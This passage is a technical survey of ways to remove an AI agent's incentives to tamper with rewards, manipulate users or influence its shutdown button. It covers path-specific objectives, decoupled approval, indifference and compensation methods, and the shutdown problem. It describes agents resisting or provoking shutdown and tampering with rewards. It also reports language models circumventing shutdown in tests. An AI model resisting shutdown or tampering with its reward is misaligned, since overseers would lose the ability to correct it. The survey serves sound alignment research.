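### Ignoring one channel

Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, proposed an early version. Let A be the agent's action, B the part of the world whose influence the agent should ignore (the "channel"), and C the outcome, which is worth U(C). The agent's policy is a set of probabilities d, one for each action. To find out whether another policy d′ would be better, the agent calculates

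v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The symbol ~ means "drawn from", and "do" means that we set a variable to a value instead of learning that it has that value. The calculation draws two separate actions, A, which determines what happens to the channel, and A′, which determines everything else. The policy d is a solution if no policy d′ scores higher than d, which means the agent can't improve on its own behaviour while treating the channel as fixed.

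Suppose we promise the barn agent 10 for any fire and make the fire the channel. If the agent plans to burn the barn, the calculation treats the fire as certain, so every action earns 10 and waiting is better because it avoids arson's cost of 1. If the agent plans to wait, every action earns 1 on average, and waiting is still the cheapest. Waiting is therefore the only solution, even though the contract pays for arson.

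Taylor and Olah illustrate the formula with a machine that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. The designers want the machine to make paperclips if nobody presses the button and to shut down if somebody does, without trying to influence whether anyone presses it. In their example, making ten paperclips leads the humans to press the button.

| Action | Button | Worth if pressed | Worth if not pressed |
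|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Not pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Not pressed | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button, because that yields 9, while pressing it yields 5 and the other two actions yield 0. Under the formula, no single action is a solution. If the agent always shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and with an unpressed button it would have done better to make ten paperclips. If it always makes ten paperclips, the humans press the button, and with a pressed button it would have done better to shut down.

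If the chance of a press is p, shutting down is worth 10p and making ten paperclips is worth 10(1 − p). The agent is indifferent between them when p is 0.5, so the solution is to pick each half the time. Both are then worth 5 in the calculation, compared with 2.5 for pressing the button and 4.5 for destroying it.

So the agent leaves the button alone, as intended. But it always earns 0, because it shuts down only when nobody presses the button and makes ten paperclips only when somebody does. The 5 appears only in a calculation that pairs each action with a button state from a different draw.

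Longer games make solutions harder to find. In a ten-step version, the humans press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. Taylor and Olah suggest making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shutting down, but this isn't a solution because another policy has a higher value. Their policy has a calculated value of 5. Given the same 50% chance of a press, an agent that makes eight paperclips, checks the button, and then stops if it has been pressed or continues to ten if it hasn't would get 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.

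### Ignoring the warnings too

An agent that ignores its effect on the button may also ignore useful information about the button. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin where the agent can see it. The agent makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button gets pressed, and a staple is worth 2 if it doesn't. The agent can't influence the button, so watching the coin does no harm, and an agent that watched it would average 2.5.

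If the agent uses the formula to choose its whole policy in advance, it ignores the coin and always makes paperclips. The calculation draws the button's state independently of the coin the agent sees, so following the coin appears to give the right product only half the time. That policy appears to be worth 1.25, while always making paperclips appears to be worth 1.5. For the same reason, a machine that saw people walking towards its shutdown button wouldn't start winding down its work.

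Armstrong suggested a different version in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. It predicts whether the button will be pressed from a fixed set of actions that the agent doesn't optimise, such as random ones. This avoids the search for a consistent mixture. But random actions may never lead anyone to press the button, in which case the agent would be sure that nobody will press it and wouldn't look.

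One option raised in the discussion below the note is to update the prediction after each observation, which would solve the coin example. The worry is that an agent might want to rewrite itself beforehand so that it doesn't update, because its earlier calculation treats the button as independent of anything it will see.

Another comment there describes how the agent could cheat by entering a lottery and arranging to press the button if it loses. The button then stays unpressed only when the agent has won, so a calculation based on cases where the button is unpressed will include only wins. Taylor and Olah's formula avoids this trick because it *sets* the button to unpressed, which does not affect the lottery.

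### Effects along chosen paths

Doctors and lawyers also need to separate one route of influence from another. In a hiring discrimination case, an applicant's sex may have affected their qualifications, which may in turn have affected the decision. The court sets that route aside and asks whether the employer would have decided differently about an applicant of the other sex with the same qualifications.

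In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl gave a general definition of *path-specific effects*. We choose a baseline action, mark the arrows in the causal diagram that we want to count, and then change the action. Marked arrows pass on the new values, while every other arrow passes on the value it would have carried under the baseline. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome.

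In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and the drug helps the patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug leads to a cure, so its total effect is 1. Its direct effect is 0, because we compare the patient with and without the drug while keeping aspirin at its baseline, which is none. The effect through aspirin alone is also 0, since aspirin without the drug does nothing. A path-specific effect therefore leaves out any benefit that needs an excluded path as well as an included one.

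A variable may also need two values at once. Suppose X affects Z, both affect W, and Z and W affect the outcome Y. To count only the path X → Z → W → Y, we calculate

Y = f_Y(Z(b), f_W(Z(a), b)),

where a is the new action and b the baseline. The new value of Z goes into W, while its baseline value goes directly into Y. This is easy to write down but, as we will see, hard to measure.

### Setting the delicate state to its baseline

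*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns Pearl's measure into an objective for an agent to maximise. It divides the world into an ordinary part and a *delicate state*, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The main example is a person's political beliefs, because nobody can write down a reward for the right beliefs, and perhaps nobody should. Other examples are the program that calculates the agent's reward, which might stop punishing the agent if the agent altered it, and the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid anyone to manipulate.

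The *path-specific objective* counts only those effects of an action on the reward that don't pass through the delicate state. Call that state Z. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the agent's choice, the objective equals

E[U(a, Z(b))],

the reward for taking action a with Z as it would have been under the default action b. If Z is the fire and the reward is 10 for a fire, this is 10 × F(b), or pay on the baseline. The earlier promise of 10 for a full water tank if a fire would have started by itself has the same form, with only the fire set to its baseline.

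With a series of decisions, the agent chooses each action as follows:

1. Start from the actual state of the world, including the actual delicate state.
2. Estimate how the delicate state would develop from there under the default behaviour.
3. Simulate each possible action and what the agent expects to do afterwards, with the delicate state following that estimate throughout.
4. Take the action with the highest total reward, observe what really happens, and begin again.

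The estimate in step 2 must not depend on the action being considered or on anything the action affects. This means cutting two kinds of arrow, because the action might change the delicate state directly or change something ordinary that changes the delicate state a day later.

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways of making the estimate:

| Method | How it estimates the delicate state | When it is suitable |
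|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulates what would happen under a trusted default policy | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | Applies a rule for how the state usually changes | The designer knows how it tends to develop |
| Fixed state | Keeps the state at its present value | It would have changed little anyway |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two to be convenient approximations. A fixed state is a poor choice for hay that is damp in May and will be dry by August, because an agent that assumed the hay would stay damp would see no reason to fill the water tank. Using the agent's real policy in step 2 would turn the method back into ordinary reinforcement learning and restore the agent's motive to influence the state.

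### The man on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A man is standing on the short path, next to a river. The long path takes so much time that most of the ice cream melts. The delicate state is the man's position.

| Action | Man on the path | Man in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
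| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Man falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the man into the river and takes the short path for a reward of 10. An agent with the path-specific objective, using a fixed state, calculates as if the man will stay where he is. In that calculation, the short path stays blocked even if the agent barges him, so it takes the long path for a reward of 1.

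To compare the two agents, Farquhar and colleagues subtract 11 for barging, a penalty that is not in either agent's reward. The ordinary agent then scores −1 and the other still scores 1. In a case this simple, a designer could add the penalty to the reward instead. The method is meant for delicate states where nobody knows what the penalty should be.

In a second version, the agent has a 0.1 chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes knocks the man into the river by accident. It then deliberately takes the short path, because the man is now actually in the river and the calculation keeps him there, which makes the short path worth 10. The agent scores 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after the penalty for its accidental pushes. If it had taken the long path after an accident, it would have scored lower by the same measure.

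The path-specific objective removes the agent's motive for pushing the man, but the agent still benefits if it pushes him anyway. The "pay unless caused" rule would remove that benefit, because the man would still be on the path if the agent hadn't pushed him. A designer could also remove it by keeping the original baseline for the whole journey. But then the agent would have to plan as if the man were still on the path even when it could see him in the river, and taking the long way round wouldn't help him.

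Letting the agent benefit from its pushes is harmless as long as they are accidents. If training has given it a habit of barging into people, it can still collect the 10, because the reward does not depend on how the man ended up in the river.

### Recommendations that change their readers

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in a simulated news service from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Krueger and colleagues wanted to know when a learning system will start changing its users to make them easier to predict. In the simulation, users who get articles they like visit more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see.

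A recommender that learns only from its latest prediction cannot learn that the articles it shows today make readers more predictable later. Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which runs many recommenders side by side and regularly replaces the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. A recommender whose past choices have made its readers predictable is more accurate, so it tends to be copied. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but their readers' interests also changed faster and further.

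The 2022 experiment used ten types of user, ten types of article and 2,000 steps, with a round of copying every ten steps. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as ordinary, on the view that a service may try to win loyalty by being good. They changed only the score that decides which recommenders get copied. Instead of testing each recommender on its users' present interests, they tested it on baseline interests, which they estimated in three ways:

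- For the policy baseline, they simulated what would have happened to users' interests under random recommendations.
- For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.
- For the fixed state, they used the interests that users had at the start.

Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three methods reduced the drift in users' interests compared with the unmodified score. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and each method added less than 15% to the training time.

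The simulated users' interests still drifted under the path-specific objective. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because these users become more interested in anything they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift, whether or not it gains from it, because it keeps showing users the topics they already like. The objective removed only the drift that came from selecting recommenders because they had changed users' interests.

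Krueger and colleagues had tried another remedy, *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. Whatever a learner does to make the next step more rewarding then benefits a different learner.

The first test was a small game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next turn's reward by 1. The designers wanted a short-sighted learner that would defect, and ordinary short-sighted training produced one. Population-based training often taught learners to cooperate with their future selves, making them far-sighted without any change to the reward. Context swapping mostly stopped this, though some small groups of learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

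Context swapping didn't work well in the news service. In the 2022 runs, it slowed learning and so reduced drift at first, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, and they caused more drift. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive to influence it but doesn't remove it. The copies also diverge over time, so each becomes a worse guide to what would have happened in the others.

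These are small tests. The barging example has two possible positions for one man, and the recommenders are networks with a single layer of 100 units. The simulation also can't show how much change in people's interests would be acceptable. No larger trial of a path-specific objective appears to have been posted on arXiv since January 2025. The nearest is the 2025 work on MONA by Farquhar and colleagues, but its results don't measure how well a designer can protect one chosen part of the world.

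### Earlier methods with the same structure

Several older proposals are path-specific objectives with a particular choice of delicate state and baseline. For example, Taylor and Olah's formula uses the agent's own policy as the baseline, and the recommender that is rewarded by a frozen model of the user's preferences uses a fixed state.

Other proposals protect the reward function itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrongly favouring rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two tiles, one that switches the reward for rocks between −1 and +1 and one that does the same for diamonds. An ordinary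 agent sets both rewards to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

One solution is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, which is fixed. Whether this works depends on what the agent assumes about its own future behaviour. If it expects a corrected reward function to change that behaviour, it avoids the user so that it can keep collecting rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow its current reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user, who then corrects the reward function, and the agent collects diamonds.

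The other solution is a *counterfactual reward function*. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and maximises that function. In the example, the agent predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, so it collects them. It gains nothing by stepping on the tiles, because this doesn't change what would have happened under the safe policy. It still has an incentive to find out what the user would have chosen, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might do this by forcefully interrogating the user.

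Both solutions assume that the reward function affects nothing else. If other agents could read it and cooperated only with agents that have certain goals, an agent would have a reason to change its reward function to win their help. A path-specific objective can avoid this assumption, because the simulation of how others respond also uses the baseline reward function.

*Decoupled approval* protects the channel through which a supervisor gives feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

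Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If it instead asks about a separately chosen action, and tampers on a fraction q of the steps, the average score is 1 + 10q for working and 10q for tampering. Working scores 1 more however often the agent tampers, so the agent learns to work.

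In a simulated three-dimensional world built to study tampering, ordinary algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled ones avoided it and still did the task well. The guarantee requires that tampering affect every answer in the same way. If the agent could raise only the scores for questions about tampering, it would learn to tamper. If tampering replaced every score with the same number, the agent would learn nothing from the steps where that happened.

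### What experiments can't measure

A designer who wants to use a path-specific objective outside a simulation has to estimate it from data. Averages from experiments are enough for a single step, but over several steps even unlimited experiments may not be enough to estimate it.

Suppose a news service can show a reader either a dull post or a funny one. After either post, half of the readers come back the next day, and those who come back develop a taste for the service. The service later earns 1 from each reader who came back and has the taste. Its designers treat the taste as delicate and make the dull post the default. The objective for the funny post then counts the readers who come back after the funny post and would have developed the taste after the dull one, which means those who would have come back after either post.

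If the same half of the readers come back after both posts, the answer is 0.5. If the funny post brings back exactly the readers the dull post would have driven away, the answer is 0. An experiment can't distinguish these cases, because each reader sees only one post that day, and half of each group comes back in both cases.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) showed in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that, in a diagram without hidden common causes, experiments fail to determine the effect if and only if the action affects some variable W along a path we count, and W affects the outcome along both a path we count and a path we have blocked. In the example, W is whether the reader comes back.

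Their example is the AIDS drug AZT. In their diagram, it can cause pneumonia, for which patients take antibiotics, and severe headaches, for which they take painkillers. We can't learn from experiments how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival directly as well as through the antibiotics, so we would need to know whether the same patient would have had pneumonia both with AZT and without it. Experiments can answer the corresponding question about painkillers, because in the diagram headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

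When an agent makes a series of decisions, the problem starts at the second step, because the first action has changed something ordinary that affects both the later reward and the delicate state. In a simulation, the designer can avoid this by running the same reader twice, with the same random numbers but a different post. With real readers, the designer has to make further assumptions about how their responses to the two posts are related.

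A poor estimate does less damage than one might expect. As long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action, the agent still has no motive to influence the delicate state. It may choose worse posts because it is wrong about what its readers would have been like, but it gains nothing by changing them. (The estimate would have to avoid relying on anything else the agent can alter, such as the petrol in a barn.)

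### Harm without a motive

The objective makes a system safe only if the delicate state can withstand an agent that isn't trying to change it. Farquhar and colleagues call such a state *stable*, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it, or even use it as a hammer. They distinguish this from protection against deliberate interference. Having to type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a software project prevents accidents but wouldn't stop a saboteur, whereas a secret password would guard against both. Their method suits states that are safe from accidents but vulnerable to sabotage, because it removes the agent's reason to sabotage them.

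Adding a fourth option to the barging example shows what happens without stability. Suppose the agent can squeeze past the man for a reward of 2, with an even chance of knocking him into the river. The reward is calculated as if the man stays on the path whatever the agent does, so the risk of his falling doesn't count against squeezing past, and the agent does it. It doesn't want him in the river, but it won't give up 1 unit of reward to keep him out.

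A designer could instead penalise any change to the delicate state, but Krueger and colleagues explain that this is often worse. People should be able to change their minds when they meet good arguments or new evidence. An agent with no stake in their opinions would leave them free to do so, whereas an agent penalised for any change might try to prevent it.

One harmful example is enough to show that a state is unstable, so instability is easier to show than stability. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. They add that these beliefs could be unstable if the articles a reader finds most interesting are also the ones that would radicalise the reader. They note that the earlier methods also depend on stability, although this was not acknowledged in the papers proposing them.

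The designer also needs to observe at least part of the delicate state, which is hard when that state consists of beliefs. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected readers' interests but let the recommenders compete for readers' loyalty. A designer who thought that a news service shouldn't try to make its readers visit more often would have to protect loyalty as well, and would get a different recommender.

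## Rewards that depend on an event the agent could influence

A designer who protects readers' interests wants the recommender not to try to change those interests. In other cases, the agent should also respond to the event that it shouldn't try to influence. For example, a robot should stop when somebody presses its shutdown button, but it shouldn't try to influence whether anybody does. *Indifference methods* aim for this combination by making the agent's reward vary with the event without giving the agent a motive to make the event more or less likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe these methods as fairly simple adjustments that a designer could make even to a reward too complex for anyone to understand fully.

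### Why the robot hands out too many wristbands

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a robot gives out wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are adults, and judging by appearance whether a customer is an adult gives the right answer for two in three. At the door, the robot can give a customer a wristband, withhold one, or check the customer's ID, which reduces its reward by 1. A human then checks one in a hundred of the customers whose ID the robot didn't check, corrects any mistake and subtracts 1 from the robot's reward for it. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

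If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look adult, its expected reward is 0.497 per customer. If it gives them to everyone, its expected reward is 0.990, because nearly every customer then brings in 1 at the bar and fines are rare.

The robot can rig whether the customer has a wristband, since it can raise the expected probability of a wristband from 0.5 to 0.995. Whether the customer is an adult is unriggable, because checking an ID moves the robot's estimate to 0 or 1 but leaves the average over all customers at 0.5.

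### Three ways to remove the motive

The *policy counterfactual*, the remedy already mentioned, makes the reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot estimates the starting situation from what it has seen and works out what would have happened under this default policy. Only adults would pass the check, so the probability of a wristband is the robot's estimated probability that the customer is an adult. However many wristbands the robot actually hands out, serving someone who looks adult is worth about 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and serving someone who looks too young is worth about −1/3.

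This method requires a default policy with informative results and a model that can predict them. The default policy can be a terrible way to run a concert, because the robot never has to follow it. The drawback, as before, is that staff can no longer control the robot with real wristbands.

The *causal counterfactual* restores some of that control by using the random human checks. The robot earns 1 for serving an adult whom a human has checked, loses 1 for serving a checked teenager, and gets nothing for serving anyone else. Checked customers have the right wristband whatever the robot did at the door, so it gains nothing from extra wristbands. The robot still uses wristbands to decide whom to serve at the bar. It serves customers who have one, since they might be checked adults but can't be checked teenagers, and refuses those who don't, since they might be checked teenagers but can't be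 checked adults.

The designer needs an auxiliary event that the robot can't influence and can never rule out. The incentive also becomes much weaker, because only one customer in a hundred counts. The bar is now worth 0.005 per customer, and a robot with even a slight penalty for pouring drinks would stop serving.

The third method is *compensation*. When the robot moves from the door to the bar, it receives a one-off adjustment equal to what it could have expected under its old reward minus what it expects under its new one. The robot will earn 1 at the bar for serving a customer with a wristband, so the adjustment subtracts 1. Once the robot is serving, it can't change the adjustment, so it still serves people with wristbands to earn the 1.

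The table shows the robot's expected reward per customer if it then does as well as it can at the bar.

| Reward | Wristbands for those who look adult | Wristbands for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.497 | 0.990 |
| Policy counterfactual | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Causal counterfactual | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Compensation | −0.003 | −0.005 |

Compensation requires good estimates of the agent's future reward under both jobs. It also removes any reason to prepare for the second one. The robot wouldn't spend a moment at the door putting drinks in the fridge, because the adjustment would cancel whatever that earned later. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent that deleted the adjustment would expect no gain or loss from doing so. They suggest taking back slightly less than the full value of the new job, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the adjustment.

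### Learning a reward without steering the lesson

Unriggability constrains only averages, and an agent can sometimes exploit that. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives an example from chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins instead. With or without the swap, the chance that the agent's reward is for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing is easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and loses on purpose.

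The paper therefore defines a stronger property. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine the reward, and the agent's actions affect only how much it learns about those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the chess example shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

The researchers compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual one on a small grid where the agent can ask its parents which career to follow. A banker gets a reward of 10 for money, a doctor gets 1 for a stethoscope, and each step subtracts about 0.1 from the reward. The ordinary agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, it gives each career's reward half weight. The counterfactual agent adopts whatever its mother *would* say, which makes its learning uninfluenceable. The results below score both agents by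 the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows | Asks its mother anyway, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks its father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks its mother: 5.0 |

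In the second case, the ordinary agent avoids a question whose answer it already knows, because asking would commit it to the less rewarding career. The third case is unriggable, since each parent is equally likely to give either answer, but the agent still picks the wrong parent to save a few steps.

The researchers concede that a process that lets humans change the reward while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designer must decide a great deal in advance, and people want a shutdown button because some of those decisions may be wrong.

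### Compensating a robot for being switched off

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They study a small version of the problem. A robot acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the robot acts again. They look for a utility function with five properties:

- The robot shuts down if somebody presses the button.
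- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to cause one.
- It builds other machines only if they obey the button too.
- Otherwise it does its normal job.

Suppose the normal job is worth 10, and the programmers press the button with probability 0.4 if the robot leaves them alone. Through persuasion, which reduces its reward by 1, the robot can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. The simplest scheme rewards the robot for the work if nobody presses the button and gives it a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does.

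| First action | Chance of a press | Shutdown pays 1 | Shutdown pays 20 | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 0.4 | 6.4 | 14 | 10 |
| Talk them out of pressing | 0.1 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke them into pressing | 0.9 | 1.8 | 18.9 | 9 |

The robot will resist shutdown if the reward for being shut down is too low, and seek shutdown if the reward is too high. A reward of 10 would work for now, but if the robot came to expect 50 from continuing to run, it would again have a reason to talk the programmers out of pressing the button.

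Soares and colleagues examine a version of Armstrong's method that adjusts the payment automatically. Let U_N be the utility for normal work, U_S the utility for shutting down, and a the robot's first action. Then

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

If shutting down is worth 1 and the robot leaves the programmers alone, f is 10 − 1 = 9. The robot then expects 1 + 9 = 10 after a press, the same as without one. The two cases match for every first action because f adds the expected value of working and subtracts the expected value of shutting down. The robot's expected total is therefore E[U_N | no press, a], which doesn't depend on the chance of a press. Persuasion would lower this total by 1 and bring no gain. Exact indemnity similarly leaves a barn's owner equally well off whether or not the barn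 is lost.

The robot still obeys the button because, after a press, f is a fixed amount that its second action can't change. If ignoring the button is worth 0, shutting down is worth 1, and f is 9, the robot gets 0 + 9 = 9 by ignoring the button and 1 + 9 = 10 by shutting down.

The timing of the calculation matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that gives the agent the reward it would expect once it has already reached the state where shutdown happens. The agent can still gain by taking a route that avoids that state.

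### Where the compensation fails

Soares and colleagues found that their function gives the robot no motive to keep the button working. In their example, the robot writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machinery obey the button would lower the robot's expected utility by 0.01, and that machinery that kept running after a press would do damage that lowers U_S by 1,000. The robot expects 9.99 if it adds the shutdown code and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the code out. The damage doesn't affect the choice because f rises by 1,000 to offset it. They prove that the robot omits the code however little utility it would lose by adding it and however large the damage.

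The robot also acts as though nobody will ever press the button, since its expected utility is the value of its work *given no press*. It might start dismantling a crane an hour before a shutdown that everybody expects. It would also accept a bet that wins 1 if nobody presses the button and loses 1,000 if somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove more generally that an agent that receives a fixed reward whenever an unriggable event occurs behaves as if the event were impossible. They present this as a useful tool, since a designer may want an agent to ignore some possibility, but it is less useful when that possibility is the agent's own shutdown.

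The worst failure arises when the robot can make the button press depend on a bad outcome. Suppose a fair coin is about to land, and heads is worth 10 to the robot and tails 0. If the robot only watches, its expected value is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the robot builds the arm. It treats a commitment to press the button after a setback as if it prevented the setback, like the agent that planned to press its button whenever it lost a lottery. A robot that couldn't reach the button might instead commit itself to doing damage after any bad outcome, so that the programmers would press the button.

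### Attempts to repair it

Taylor and Olah's formula avoids the coin trick the same way it avoids the lottery trick, by *setting* the button to unpressed. The arm is then worth only 5 minus the cost of building it.

*Human Control* (2023) goes further with a method called causal indifference. The agent adds two values: the value of its work if we set the human's instruction to "carry on", and a large penalty for failing to shut down if we set it to "stop". On the building site, with a penalty of 1,000, adding the shutdown code yields 9.99 + 0 and leaving it out yields 10 − 1,000. The agent therefore doesn't build machines that ignore the button. But the paper's guarantee assumes that the agent will keep its overseers well enough informed to ask for a shutdown when they should, and nothing in the sum rewards it for doing so.

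Another proposal splits the agent into two parts, each of which can veto any action. One part values normal work and plans as though the button will stay unpressed, while the other values shutting down and plans as though somebody will press it. Each part is willing to hand control to the other if its own assumption proves wrong, because it expects to lose nothing by doing so. The shutdown part therefore takes over after a press, and until then it vetoes creating any machine that would keep running afterwards. Neither part expects to gain from manipulating the button, since each treats the button's state as settled.

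Critics have raised several objections:

- When a veto means doing nothing, the shutdown part may veto all work, unless it values some work above doing nothing.
- Both parts want an accurate reading of the button, but neither cares whether people can reach it. They might lock it in a vault.
- An outsider who knows that the button moves when a person presses it could win bets against an agent that plans as if it didn't.
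- Either part could gain by disabling the other and its veto.

In a model with one chance to press the button, the proposal handles both the coin trick and the building site. But extending it to many chances requires one part for every moment when the button could be pressed, and each part would have a veto over any long-term investment.

Designers can avoid the balancing by building an agent that wants what its user wants but is unsure what that is. Such an agent has reason to accept shutdown, because the user's decision to shut it down is evidence of what the user wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this assumes the agent already tries to serve a human's utility, and that getting an agent to do so is itself a hard problem. The paper instead offers a transformation that can be applied to any goal, and reports that it satisfies four of the 2015 requirements, with an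 extension for the machines an agent builds. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward whose discounted sum an agent maximises can meet all five requirements across a class of environments in which, among other things, the agent can rewrite its own reward.

### Why usefulness and indifference conflict

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, examines how far the difficulty extends beyond particular utility functions. His agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. He proves that, under six conditions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. The conditions include that the agent thinks one step ahead, has consistent preferences, and doesn't care about manipulating the button for its own sake.

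An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but Thornley shows that a useful agent will usually have one. Imagine an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts in each. If it is indifferent between 5 facts in a short run and 3 in a long run, it must prefer 4 in a long run to 5 in a short one. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one, so in at least 30 it has a reason to influence the button.

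The argument assumes *completeness*, meaning that, of any two options, the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. Thornley's last theorem uses this assumption to show that a patient agent will give something up to influence the button. An agent that would give up 1 fact today to find 3 more tomorrow prefers 4 facts followed by 7 to 5 followed by 4. If it regards 5 followed by 4 and 5 followed by shutdown as exactly equal, it must also prefer 4 followed by 7 to 5 followed by shutdown. So it will give up a fact today to avoid being switched off tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

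Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how much danger can be inferred from the theorems. The theorems describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares at all about people's wishes may treat disobeying it as bad in itself. He compares this to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told. This is a fair objection to inferring catastrophe from the theorems alone. It helps less with the engineering problem, because Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if the agent doesn't care about people's wishes.

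Thorstad reviews mixed evidence from real systems. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. In a later test of three leading models, the resistance disappeared once the instructions explained how to comply. Some of the resistance was probably confusion about which instruction took priority.

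### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley suggests giving up completeness. The agent would have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is a possible course of the agent's whole run. It would prefer 5 facts to 4 in runs of the same length, but have no preference between any short run and any long one, even if the long one yielded far more. This lack of preference differs from indifference, which a small improvement to either run would turn into a preference. If the agent had to choose between runs of different lengths, it would pick at random.

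With some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probabilities of the different lengths and compares actions only within each length. Suppose leaving the button alone yields 4 in a short run and 10 in a long one, and blocking it lowers the yield by 1 in either. If blocking cuts the chance of a short run from 0.4 to 0.1, an ordinary agent blocks the button, because doing so raises the expected yield from 7.6 to 8.4. A POST agent compares 4 with 3 for the short run and 10 with 9 for the long one, so it leaves the button alone. Unlike the compensated robot, it still gives some weight to the possibility of an early shutdown when it plans.

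Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can step on a button that lengthens the game. The training reward shrank when an agent kept choosing the same game length, which taught it to vary its choice. The agents learned to choose among the lengths almost evenly and to collect nearly all the coins available at each length.

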